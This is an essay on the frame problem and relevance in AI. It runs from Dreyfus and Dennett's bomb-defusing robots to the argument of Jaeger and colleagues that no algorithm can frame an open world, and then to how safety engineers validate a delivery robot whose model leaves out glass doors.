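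One objection is that physics has done extremely well by isolating simple systems, describing them exactly and then combining the descriptions. In the 1970s AI researchers hoped to do the same with "micro-worlds". The best known was the blocks world of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that obeyed typed commands about simulated blocks on a table. The Dreyfus brothers answered that physics can combine its simple systems because the same laws hold in all of them. They argued that the business world and the world of the theatre cannot be separated in this way, because each makes sense only to people who already share a background of ordinary human concerns. This is partly a claim about results, and there they had a good case, because nobody managed to extend a micro-world into anything like common sense. But Dreyfus never denied that rules work inside a micro-world, where the designers have decided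 in advance what can matter.

### Three robots and a racehorse

The best-known illustration of the relevance problem is in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

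Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The designers then build a third robot that can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant. It is still there when the bomb goes off.

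The third robot matters most, because a rule for ignoring irrelevant facts saves no time if the robot has to inspect each fact to apply it. With Reiter's axioms, the second robot would not need its proof about the walls, but only because the designers had already listed everything that changes a wall's colour. Good indexing doesn't solve the problem either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But that doesn't explain how a system works out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

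Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), gave a general reason for expecting this to be hard. He compared deciding what to believe with confirming a scientific theory. Nobody can say in advance which established facts will bear on a hypothesis, and a discovery in botany might matter in astronomy. How plausible a belief is also depends on how well it fits with everything else one believes, and a program that processes a few stored sentences at a time has no access to that. Fodor wrote, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, that if someone asked why a digital computer should be able to do this, "the answering silence would be deafening". His pessimism carries some weight because he himself believed that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations.

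Fodor later added a puzzle about vocabulary. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Logic can easily express "fridgeon", but it has no rule for deciding that "broken" is a useful word and "fridgeon" is not. The designers of the delivery robot make that choice when they pick its fluents, much as Savage's cook does when she leaves the weather out of her decision about the omelet.

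Dreyfus's own example, which he first used in the 1960s, was betting on a horse. A bettor can usually consider just the horse's age, past performance, jockey and competition. Occasionally something else is decisive, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner. Experienced gamblers can see that such a fact matters when they come across it. Dreyfus wrote that this ability "seems magical", since anything might be relevant to anything else.

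Papert thought this compared the machine with a person who does not exist. Dreyfus had argued that a machine that leaves out possible factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any other human will too, because people at racetracks often miss factors like the goldenrod. He also complained that Dreyfus asked only whether computers could do something, not how much or how well. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play one by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and Dreyfus lost.

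Sheldon Chow argues in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (2013) that people do not solve the general relevance problem either. If people cannot pick out what matters from everything they know, their success cannot show that they have a special way of doing it. The premise that people act sensibly must then mean only that they manage well enough.

Wheeler argues that giving a machine rules of thumb to limit what it considers does not solve the problem. If the right moment to use a rule depends on the context, the program has to recognize the context, and the regress starts again. If the rule applies everywhere, it will reduce the number of facts considered, but there is no reason to expect the facts it leaves out to be the irrelevant ones.

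Papert and Chow are right that considering everything that might matter is the wrong standard, and Dreyfus should not have held machines to it. But people are selective about what they ignore. Someone at the racetrack ignores the colour of the stable door but notices that the jockey has his arm in a sling, and a blanket limit on thinking time does not explain the difference. The remaining question is how often a system overlooks something that matters, and nobody can answer that from the regress.

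### Knowing how

Dreyfus came to think that the context that stops the regress is not a body of facts. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a reissue of the 1972 book with a new introduction, Dreyfus (1992) explained that by 1979 he saw the everyday understanding that lets us notice what is relevant as a kind of know-how. Two older arguments support this view.

Ryle described another regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then acting on it. People can consult a rule well or badly. A chess player, for example, can remember a good maxim and use it at the wrong moment. If consulting the maxim well required consulting a second rule, consulting that rule well would require a third, and so on, and the player would never move a piece. Unlike Dreyfus's regress, which concerns facts and the situations that give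 them meaning, Ryle's concerns applying rules, so the robot would face it even if it had recognized its situation correctly.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a face among a thousand without being able to say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives a rule for staying up on a bicycle: for a given angle of lean, the rider should steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

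Dreyfus used the same bicycle example in 1972 to separate a rule that describes what someone does from a rule the person follows. The planets move in accordance with differential equations without solving them. His brother then gave an account of how skills develop, which Dreyfus called the missing argument. A beginner at chess applies strict rules about features such as material balance. With practice the player starts to see weaknesses and goals, and a grandmaster just sees the move. We may once have learned to tie our shoelaces by a rule, but Dreyfus wrote that supposing we still follow it unconsciously is like supposing that cyclists who learned on training wheels now have invisible ones.

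Critics replied that this describes only how expertise feels, and that the brain could be following rules its owner never notices. Papert had made the point in 1968, when he observed that people see a clear blue sky without noticing the mosaic of retinal cells they see it with. Polanyi's examples also show only that the person with the skill cannot state the rules, and someone else might be able to. Engineers can write control equations that keep a riderless bicycle upright, though they could not have got them by interviewing cyclists.

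Philosophers have also challenged the distinction between know-how and knowledge-that. On Wheeler's reconstruction, this part of Dreyfus's case holds that the representations AI programs store are a form of knowledge-that, while the skill of responding to a context is know-how. Since know-how does not reduce to knowledge-that, those representations cannot explain the skill. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), deny that know-how is irreducible. They first argue that Ryle's regress depends on a false premise, that every use of propositional knowledge begins with a separate act of considering the proposition. A person leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without considering that proposition. On their own account, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. You must also know this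 under what they call a practical mode of presentation, which the swimming instructor's pupil lacked.

If Stanley and Williamson are right, Dreyfus's argument from know-how, as Wheeler states it, loses a premise, but the programmer gains very little. The cyclist knows a proposition about a way of riding, which we pick out by pointing and saying "that way". A programmer could type "that is a way to ride a bicycle" into a database, but this would not help control the steering motor. The cyclist differs from someone who cannot ride in knowing the proposition under a practical mode of presentation. Stanley and Williamson tie this mode to complex dispositions to act, so adding another sentence to the database would not supply it. Their theory describes what a skilled person knows, but not whether the brain stores that knowledge, or a machine could store it, as an explicit representation.

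A programmer could instead write a procedure that has the right dispositions, and neither Ryle nor Polanyi proves that this is impossible. It works for balancing a bicycle, but the control loop then does the balancing without using the stored sentence.

### Machines without a stored description

From the mid-1980s, some AI researchers took the criticism seriously and built systems that worked without a detailed model of the world. Dreyfus reviewed three of these efforts in 2007 and thought two had failed.

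Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal description of their surroundings, which can go out of date when something moves. Dreyfus called this an important advance. But the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn, so in his words they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". He was harsher about Cog, the humanoid robot Brooks went on to build with Dennett's involvement. He quoted his brother's remark that one might as well credit the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon, and said that Cog had met none of its goals and was already in a museum.

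Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at the player. Pengi represented roles, such as a block close enough to kick, rather than particular blocks, and treated whatever filled a role in the same way. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood one part of Heidegger better than he had himself, that we encounter tools in terms of what to do with them and not as objects with properties. But Dreyfus called Pengi a dead end because Agre had decided beforehand everything that could be relevant in the game, and the program learned nothing from playing.

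Wheeler defends robots of this general kind by dividing the relevance problem in two. The first part is acting flexibly within a context, and the second is coping when the context changes and nobody can list the contexts that might arise. The delivery robot faces the first when it has to steer round a pram on an ordinary crossing, and the second when it has to realize that police now control the junction.

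Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms can handle the first part. One of his examples is a robot by Barbara Webb that imitates a female cricket finding a mate. The cricket turns towards whichever ear vibrates more strongly. The nerve cells between her ears and legs recover at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so she doesn't respond to other sounds. She needs no rule to decide whether a sound is relevant. Another robot, by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues, steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Each time it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles from its own position and uses the map to choose its next heading. Wheeler calls such maps action-oriented representations. They represent the world in terms of what the robot should do next, so it never has to work out what they are relevant to.

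Dreyfus had objected, in reply to an earlier book of Wheeler's, that any representation brings the frame problem back, because the system must still select the right one. Wheeler's position seems stronger here, because a map with only one possible use leaves nothing to select. But evolution or an engineer has then fixed the context in advance, which was Dreyfus's complaint about Brooks. Wheeler acknowledges that no collection of special-purpose mechanisms obviously solves the second part of the problem. For that part, he looks to systems in which every component keeps changing how the others work. His examples are GasNets, small artificial neural networks in which simulated gases spread through the network and alter how its neurons respond. GasNets had managed simple homing and discrimination tasks, and he describes the evidence as "far from decisive".

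The third effort that Dreyfus reviewed, and the only one he endorsed, was a similar kind of system, modeled by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. Freeman had recorded from the brains of rabbits as they learned smells. He found that the whole olfactory bulb takes part in every smell and settles into one of several stable patterns of activity, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern corresponds to what the smell means to the rabbit, such as something to eat, and not to the chemical itself. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the others shift a little. Dreyfus took this to show how past experience could change what an animal notices without any stored facts for it to search. Freeman had also programmed his model on a computer.

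This extrapolates far from a rabbit's sense of smell, and Freeman did not claim to know in detail how learning produces the patterns. Dreyfus said that time would tell, but he also argued that things are significant to us because of our needs, our bodies and our culture. A computer model of the brain would therefore also need a model of a body very much like ours, with its pleasures and pains, before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. He thought there was no chance of anyone building such a model of the body.

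### Explicit rules and neural networks

Dreyfus's approval of Freeman helps show which systems the regress argument covers. Freeman's model runs on a digital computer, which follows explicit instructions at every step. But the instructions are about numbers, and none of them states that carrots are food. The argument is aimed at systems whose knowledge of the world consists of readable facts and rules, so it does not apply to everything a computer can run.

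In 1992, Dreyfus wrote that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible, but that the research had reached a dead end and gave no reason to expect success. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who defended rules, had argued that symbols must underlie intelligence because no one had a specific rival explanation. Dreyfus welcomed neural networks, which provided one. The designer of a network supplies examples that each pair a situation with a response, and the network adjusts its connections until it produces the right responses, without anyone writing down which features matter. Dreyfus found this much more plausible than the idea he and his brother had previously offered, that the brain stores something like holograms of past situations.

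Dreyfus and Dreyfus had expressed doubts about networks four years earlier. A network is useful only if it generalizes sensibly from its examples to new cases, and the brothers asked what makes a generalization sensible. When a network gives a surprising answer, its designer says it has failed to generalize, but one could equally say it has learned a different pattern that also fits the examples. Designers dealt with this by restricting in advance the patterns a network could learn, which put their own judgment of relevance back into the machine. The brothers suspected that a network would need human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to generalize as people do. They wrote that the approach might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

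These doubts may be right, but they do not follow from the regress, which depends on the premise that the system recognizes its situation by applying explicit rules to explicit facts. A trained network does not work that way. Extending the conclusion to learned models, as Jaeger and colleagues do when they extend it to every algorithm, requires a different argument. If Dreyfus's premises are true, they establish that a finite system cannot determine what is relevant in an open context using explicit rules alone.

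## The claim that no algorithm can frame an open world

In a 2024 paper, Johannes Jaeger and four co-authors argue that no algorithm can frame a situation in an open world, while every organism can, even a bacterium. Jaeger is a philosopher and former academic biologist in Vienna, and his co-authors include the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher Denis Walsh. They define an algorithm as any finite set of symbols encoding operations that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. This definition covers both Reiter's axioms and trained neural networks, so their argument applies to such networks even though Dreyfus's regress of contexts does not.

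They call this ability relevance realization, a term Vervaeke and two others used in 2012 to describe how people pick out what matters. An organism has to do this before it can infer anything, because inference needs a problem whose parts are already defined.

### The steps of the argument

To solve a problem formally, a program needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a space of options to search. Jaeger and colleagues first argue that nobody can define this space for an open world. The features of a street that might affect a delivery may be infinite in number, since we can describe the street in ever finer detail and divide it up in endless ways. Even if they are finite, they are indefinite, meaning that nobody can say in advance which features to include.

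Relevant features have no common property that could replace the list. A fallen cable, a wave of the hand and a smell of gas have in common only that each sometimes matters. The paper compares relevance to fitness in biology, where no trait makes an animal fit in every environment.

A program might instead search for the right search space, but that search would need a space of its own, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop this regress, for the reason Wheeler gave. Unlike Dreyfus's regress, this one concerns optimization. Engineers train networks by optimization, so the regress threatens learned models too.

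Proponents of this claim conclude that no limited being can construct a complete formal theory of relevance. Yet organisms do pick out what is relevant, because they could not survive otherwise. If no algorithm can do this, organisms must do it some other way. On their view, machines do not face the problem, because someone has already supplied their variables, data and objectives.

### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

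Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) had already made this point about lists in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, using the example of a screwdriver. People use it to turn screws, but also to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Each use is an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's word for an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent. The list of a screwdriver's affordances is never finished, because new goals and new objects keep adding to it. For example, nobody in 1900 could have listed prising the back off a mobile phone.

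A program also cannot deduce one use of an object from another. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners. You cannot infer that it will crack coconuts from the fact that it makes a good paperweight. *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a 2021 paper by Kauffman and Roli, adds that these uses have no natural order, and neither do the uses of a single protein, which may catalyze a reaction, carry a load or absorb light.

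Roli and his co-authors then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. If it moves around at random, it may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. They ask how it would know that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "moved to the left" will not. If the task takes several steps, the robot cannot tell after each one whether it is getting closer, so it would succeed only by luck. They grant that a planning program could find the solution if given a list of the block's properties, a rule that hard, sharp corners break breakable things, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. In that case, they think, the program has not discovered anything new.

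The example is weaker than it looks. Nobody has to derive the block's use for cracking coconuts from its use as a paperweight, because both follow from the same facts: the block is heavy and rigid and has corners. Anyone who has cracked an egg on the edge of a bowl has already learned part of what they need to know to crack a coconut. Experience can produce a general expectation about hard edges, which then applies to objects that nobody had in mind.

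Roli and colleagues resist this because they hold that all algorithms operate deductively. Each step a program takes does follow from the last by a rule, but the program's conclusions about the world need not be deductions from what its programmers told it. A weather program can follow its instructions exactly and still be wrong about tomorrow's rain. Their better point is that induction depends on an earlier choice of what to keep track of. Someone has to pick out ravens and blackness before anyone can infer from many black ravens that all ravens are black.

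### Organisms and their goals

On this account, organisms can pick out what is relevant because they have to keep making themselves. A living cell builds its own enzymes, which drive the reactions that supply material for more enzymes and for the membrane that holds the cell together. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A candle flame also keeps going while it has fuel, but it does not make its own parts. A cell dies if it stops producing itself, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, to continue existing, and some things are good or bad for it. Since relevance depends on goals, Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to a system with no goals of its own.

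Their simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from toxins. It does this without intent, out of an inherited habit that worked for its ancestors, and they treat the habit as a basic expectation about what will happen next. They also stress that relevance depends on the organism and its surroundings together. Water is like syrup to a tiny paramecium, which has to drill through it, but a porpoise barely notices its viscosity.

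The goals, actions and affordances of more complex animals keep changing one another. An animal that moves towards food may find a new threat, which changes what it wants and what it can do next. It also switches between competing strategies, such as exploring new places and exploiting a known one, according to how well each is working.

The delivery robot does none of this. It doesn't grow its own battery or repair its own wheels, and it would lose nothing by standing on the kerb for ever. It has no wants of its own and delivers the parcel only because the company wants it delivered.

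### Complete theories and getting by

Even if the first half of the argument is right and nobody can write a complete theory of relevance, the robot might still cross streets well. The argument shows at most that every program would frame at least one situation badly, which is also true of every human pedestrian.

The lack of a common property doesn't rule out an algorithm either. Junk emails share no single feature, and their senders keep inventing new kinds, but filters trained on examples catch most of them. If the members of a class share nothing, no short definition will pick them out, but a program with millions of adjustable numbers might still identify them well enough.

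The larger difficulty is that the argument judges organisms and algorithms by different standards. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms choose actions that are good enough, and that even the bacterium's habit can fail, since there may be no food at the top of the sugar gradient. So when they say that organisms solve the problem of relevance, they mean that organisms do well enough, but when they say that algorithms cannot solve it, they mean that no formal theory covers every case. The conclusion that organisms are not algorithms follows only if the standard is the same for both. Organisms also fail to cover every case, and the argument has not yet shown that algorithms cannot do well enough. A short program could reproduce the bacterium's rule for swimming, for example, because the bacterium has so few options.

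Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed a theory of how people work out what a speaker means. Critics complained that the theory did not solve Fodor's version of the frame problem. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996), Sperber and Wilson agreed that it did not, but replied that the critics were wrong to take Fodor's version so seriously.

Jaeger and colleagues concede that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, though only superficially. They describe their argument as one about incompleteness, meaning that something always escapes the formal description. Roli and colleagues allow that powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may still be possible, but they rule out general intelligence in a stricter sense that includes setting one's own goals. These concessions matter more to an engineer than the impossibility claim, because nobody can use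 that claim, or Dreyfus's regress, to estimate how often a robot will go wrong.

### Whether a fixed format is a fixed frame

One reply in defense of this claim does not depend on completeness. It is that a program cannot change its frame because it has only one, which consists of its instructions, its data format and its objective. If a programmer gives it several frames and a rule for switching between them, these form one bigger frame. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this argument to language models. He argues that any correlations such a model finds were already in its training data, even if no human could have spotted them, and that "the algorithm's model of the world is its world".

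This claim conflates the set of inputs a system can receive with how the system interprets them, either of which might be called a frame. Suppose the robot's camera has a million pixels, each with 256 shades of grey, so that it can produce 256 to the power of a million different images. The designers fixed this set when they chose the camera, and it already includes pictures of objects that nobody has invented yet. Their choice did not settle which images show a safe crossing, or which part of an image matters. Settling that is framing, and training can change it. With the same camera and the same learning rule, a network might ignore rental scooters at first and brake for them after it has learned from examples.

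If a fixed input format were enough to confine a system to one frame, people would be confined too, since our eyes respond to only a narrow band of light. The paper comes close to this point when it objects that predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own sensory input, takes a fixed set of sensory channels for granted and does not explain where they come from. That objection to the theory is reasonable, but if an animal can realize relevance with fixed channels supplied by evolution, then fixed channels are not what stops a machine from doing so.

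Roli and colleagues answer the objection from machine learning much as the Dreyfus brothers did, by pointing out that designers have to choose the variables in which a program looks for correlations and how to measure its success. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that a system learns from raw data with no assumptions. But it does not set machines apart, because animals are also born with biases about what to learn.

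Roli and colleagues make a more interesting comparison with Lego. Bricks can combine in an unlimited number of ways, but only as their studs allow. Once someone adds sticky tape and a knife, nobody can say in advance what the pieces or the joints will be. Roli and colleagues place algorithms in the world of bricks alone and people in the world with tape and a knife. But a robot also acts in that second world. If its gripper snaps a brick in half, its camera will record two pieces that no programmer described.

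Jaeger and his coauthors considered robots and concluded that a body doesn't help, because the program controlling it is still formal. But a formal program can be in a world much larger than itself. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models this mathematically, treating the environment as one large computation that also runs the agent. Jaeger could object that such an environment is still a formal system, but for the agent it could be a large world in Savage's sense. So algorithms cannot be confined to small worlds by definition.

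### Evolution and training

If the regress of search spaces stops machines from framing an open world, it should stop bacteria too. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this conclusion by appealing to natural selection. Variants arose, and those that responded to the right chemicals survived, without any bacterium searching a space of possible frames. But training also works by trial and error, starting a network with arbitrary settings and keeping the adjustments that reduce its errors. If selection could end the regress without anyone first formalizing what matters, it is hard to see why training could not.

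The paper's main answer is that the goal of training comes from outside the program. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by receiving rewards. According to the paper, words like "reward" are only metaphors there because the designers set the target, whereas an organism's drive to persist is its own.

This difference is real, but it bears on whether the robot wants anything, not on whether it can notice what affects the delivery. A fallen cable endangers the parcel no matter who wants it delivered. Jaeger and colleagues describe a feature's relevance as a function of the organism's goals and of how the situation helps or hinders them. That function still gives an answer if we replace the organism's goals with the company's. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which draws on their work, describes values as filters that determine which parts of a complex world deserve attention.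 Such a filter could come from natural selection or from an engineer.

A weaker form of their point about goals does matter in practice. Organisms have many conflicting goals whose priority changes with the situation, while a training target is usually much cruder. If the company scores its robot only on punctuality, the robot may learn to ignore the child on the kerb. That would be a serious failure to frame the situation, caused by what the designers left out of the target. But designers can improve a target, and the argument does not show that every improvement will fall short of what operating on a street requires.

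Roli and colleagues also claim that everything an AI system does is determined by its inputs and nothing comes from the history of its own internal organization. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, replied that language models have plenty of such history in the gigabytes of weights they acquired in training. This seems correct as far as it goes, since two networks with the same design but different training will respond differently to the same picture. Roli and colleagues could answer that a network's weights do not maintain themselves as a cell does, but they would then be returning to the point about self-production and giving up the claim about inputs.

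### From "cannot be formalized" to "cannot be computed"

Jaeger and colleagues support their conclusion by citing Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. They suggest that if mathematics cannot be completely formalized, it is no surprise that the large world cannot be either. This is an analogy, since Gödel's proof builds a statement that refers to its own provability, and Jaeger and colleagues construct nothing similar for relevance. Jaeger himself called it an analogue in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

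The analogy with Gödel's incompleteness result also supports the opposing view. Roli and colleagues point out that number theory still works for most problems despite that result, that the exceptions are very rare in practice, and that one can always extend a formal model to cover a new case. A robot whose understanding of streets was incomplete only in this way would be a great success.

Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whose argument is more mathematical. He drew an abstract diagram of a cell in which every process that makes something is the product of another process in the cell. He argued that no computable model could capture such a system completely. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the diagram in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computation a Turing machine can perform. Jaeger and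 colleagues accept this result but reply that the lambda calculus version reproduces only the diagram's circular logic, whereas the parts of a real cell physically build one another and none can start working until the rest are there. They add that Rosen's claim seems to miss the point, because the issue is whether life can be formalized, not whether it can be computed.

This reply protects their view of cells but weakens their conclusion about machines. A simulated cell makes no real enzymes, but framing a street doesn't require making a substance. The robot has to decide to wait for the police officer, and if a program computes that decision, the robot actually stops. Similarly, a cash register can add up a bill even though no formal model captures everything about a human cashier.

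Another argument that relevance realization cannot be formal is that it is the act of formalizing. But a process that turns something informal into symbols can still be explainable. For example, engineers can explain how a camera turns light into numbers.

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) nevertheless claims to formalize relevance realization within a mathematical theory of embodied intelligence. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns Vervaeke's theory into computational principles for organizing more information than can be handled at once. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably call both partial emulations. They already say that the original account by Vervaeke and others remained within a computational framework.

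### Cantwell Smith, and Landgrebe and Smith

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, reaches a related conclusion by another route in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, which computers do extremely well. Judgment starts from the idea that we divide the world into objects rather than finding it already divided. Our divisions are always partial, and we have to take responsibility when they do not fit. According to Jaeger and colleagues, Smith holds that this requires genuine care, which algorithmic systems do not have. His argument is about commitment to the world, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can list a street's features. It also allows for a machine that reckons well enough to cross the street while a person takes responsibility for it.

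In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the human brain is a complex system whose parts and interactions keep changing, and that no mathematics can model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that it will never have human-level intelligence. One objection is that a machine might do a task without modelling the brain of a person who does it. They answer that human language and behaviour are also complex in this sense, so no training sample represents them properly. Engineers have more reason to worry about this second argument because it concerns the data, but they would have to measure how far a sample from last year misrepresents this year's streets.

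### What would count against the claim

Roli and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell by observation whether a system has real agency or is a sophisticated algorithm mimicking it, in which case their argument may have "no practical importance". They reply that their account explains more than its rival, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and they expect laboratories to test those abilities soon. Such tests would teach us about cells but would not settle whether a machine can frame an open setting such as a street.

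The claim's proponents do not count surprising behaviour as evidence against it, because a chess program that astonishes its opponent is still following rules. They take the same view of Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of these programs became parasites on others, a possibility that the proponents say was implicit in the set-up from the start. One could say that about anything a program does, so by this standard no program's behaviour could refute the claim.

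Jaeger himself leaves more room for being wrong. In his 2023 paper he called artificial general intelligence "extremely unlikely" in the current framework and predicted that, if it ever arrived, it would come from a biological laboratory. In the 2026 interview he accepted that a device with judgment is possible in principle, though it would need a radically different design and have to maintain itself.

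He came closest to naming an observation that would settle the question when he discussed replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial devices. He expects the mind to fail at some point unless the devices can improvise as living cells do, and he called the timing of that failure an empirical question. If ordinary computing devices replaced every neuron and the person carried on as before, he would be wrong. Nobody will be able to run that experiment soon, but he also made two predictions that ordinary events could prove wrong: companies that replace their staff with AI will discover that it lacks judgment, and nobody will automate the teaching of middle-school children, which he does himself.

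He accepts that AI researchers may legitimately define intelligence by performance alone. Under that definition, his argument predicts very little about the delivery robot, except that someone else will have to choose its goals and repair it.

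## What a finite model of an open context leaves out

Safety engineers have to decide whether a robot may go out on the street, regardless of how philosophers settle their argument. Poddey and colleagues assume that nobody can describe an open context completely. They ask how this affects the evidence that a machine is safe, and how a design team should work with a description it knows is incomplete.

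### Purpose, context and realization

They treat every design task as a triangle of purpose, context and realization. For an automated car, the purpose might be driving on a highway, the context German highways in daytime, and the realization the technical system that drives the car. For the delivery robot, the purpose is bringing parcels to customers, the context is the pavements and entrance halls of one city, and the realization is a small wheeled machine with a laser scanner.

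Nobody can state the context, the purpose or the realization completely. The context is open, and the purpose rests on expectations that people have never put into words. Poddey and colleagues therefore separate what the specification states from what its writers meant. For example, "Deliver promptly" does not rule out cutting through a funeral procession, though everyone at the company would rule it out if asked. The realization is hard to describe because its behaviour emerges from how its components work together.

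The three also depend on one another. Metal structures beside a road may matter to a car with radar, while heat matters little unless the car has a sensor that responds to it. The team therefore cannot finish listing the street's relevant features before designing the robot, because changing the robot's sensors changes the list.

### The deductive gap

Poddey and colleagues distinguish three objects. The model is everything the team uses to think about the robot and its street, including the specification, the simulator and the assumptions in the engineers' heads. The actual behaviour is what the finished robot does on real streets. The set of perfectly valid solutions contains every combination of purpose, context and machine that carries no risk.

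Engineers can work directly only with the model. If an all-knowing observer could draw the exact boundary of the perfectly valid set, the team would only have to verify the robot, which means checking it against a complete written standard. Validation is the harder job of finding out whether the robot does what people need in the real world, which it can fail to do even if it meets every line of its specification.

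A team turns an idea into a product in steps. It writes the idea down, derives requirements from it, divides them among functions and then writes code. Each step replaces the description with a more definite one, which is faithful to the original only under certain assumptions. If an assumption is false, there is a deductive gap between the model and reality. Poddey and colleagues also use this term for models that engineers generalize from observations, so the name is slightly misleading. They consider such gaps worse than random hardware faults in one respect, because a false assumption in the design affects every robot in the fleet, while a fault such as a worn bearing stops only one.

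### The glass door

Suppose the team tries to list everything the robot may meet between the kerb and the customer: people, dogs, bins, bicycles, wooden doors and steel gates. Nobody thinks of glass doors. The scanner measures distance by timing reflected light. Most of the light goes through clean glass, so the robot treats a closed glass door as an opening.

The team then refines its model by measuring how fast dogs run, separating wheeled bins from fixed ones and writing forty requirements about steel gates. None of this work adds the glass door, because it all starts from a list without one. Poddey and colleagues trace the problem to the way engineers divide up large projects, with each stage working only from what the previous stage handed over. Later refinement cannot restore what an earlier stage left out. The team has to return at least to the first description of the context, where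 it lost the glass door, and redo the work that depends on that description. It may also need another sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, since sound bounces off glass. Going back wastes some of the checking already done, so Poddey and colleagues want engineers to justify each step before they build on it.

The test engineers use the same list, so neither their simulator nor their test course has glass doors. The robot completes 5,000 runs without hitting anything, and more runs under the same conditions would not reveal the omission. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument, because the tests seem to support a false belief. They think it does more harm than missing evidence. A team that has run no tests knows it still has something to find out, but this team has results that seem to show that the robot stops for every obstacle.

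Tests drawn from a model can still find many faults. If the robot behaves as the model predicts and that behaviour is dangerous, a careful test can reveal it. But such tests don't help where the robot behaves differently from the model. The difference can also stay hidden after release. The robot might deliver safely for a year because all its customers happen to have wooden doors, then fail when one of them moves to an office block with a different kind of door.

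### Why a sample may not be representative

Instead of relying on its list, the team could send some robots out and record whatever they encounter. They would probably find a few glass doors. But the results support a conclusion about all deliveries only if the recorded ones are representative of them. To judge that, the team has to know which differences between deliveries matter to this robot, so it still needs the analysis of purpose, context and realization that it had hoped the sample would replace.

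Part of the difficulty is that some situations are rare. If one delivery in 2,000 involves a closed glass door, a random sample of 1,000 deliveries has about a 61 per cent chance of including none. A larger sample would fix that, but if the team collected its sample in a suburb full of wooden doors, even another million deliveries there would not help. A sample also goes out of date, since it cannot include anything that appears on the streets after the team collects it.

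*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure part of the problem by comparing the share of test scenarios in each category of driving conditions with that category's estimated share in real operation. Its example describes driving by five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), each with two values, which gives 32 categories. One of its measures runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A value of 0.05 means that the two sets of shares differ by at most five percentage points for any group of categories. Because the real shares are estimated from limited data, the paper gives a range instead of a single figure.

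This is more honest than treating whatever data one has as the truth, but someone must first choose the factors. A set of tests could match a city's deliveries perfectly in all 32 categories and still contain no glass doors, because door material is not one of the factors. The team can add it once someone thinks of it. But adding every factor that might matter soon becomes impractical, since twenty factors with two values each make more than a million categories.

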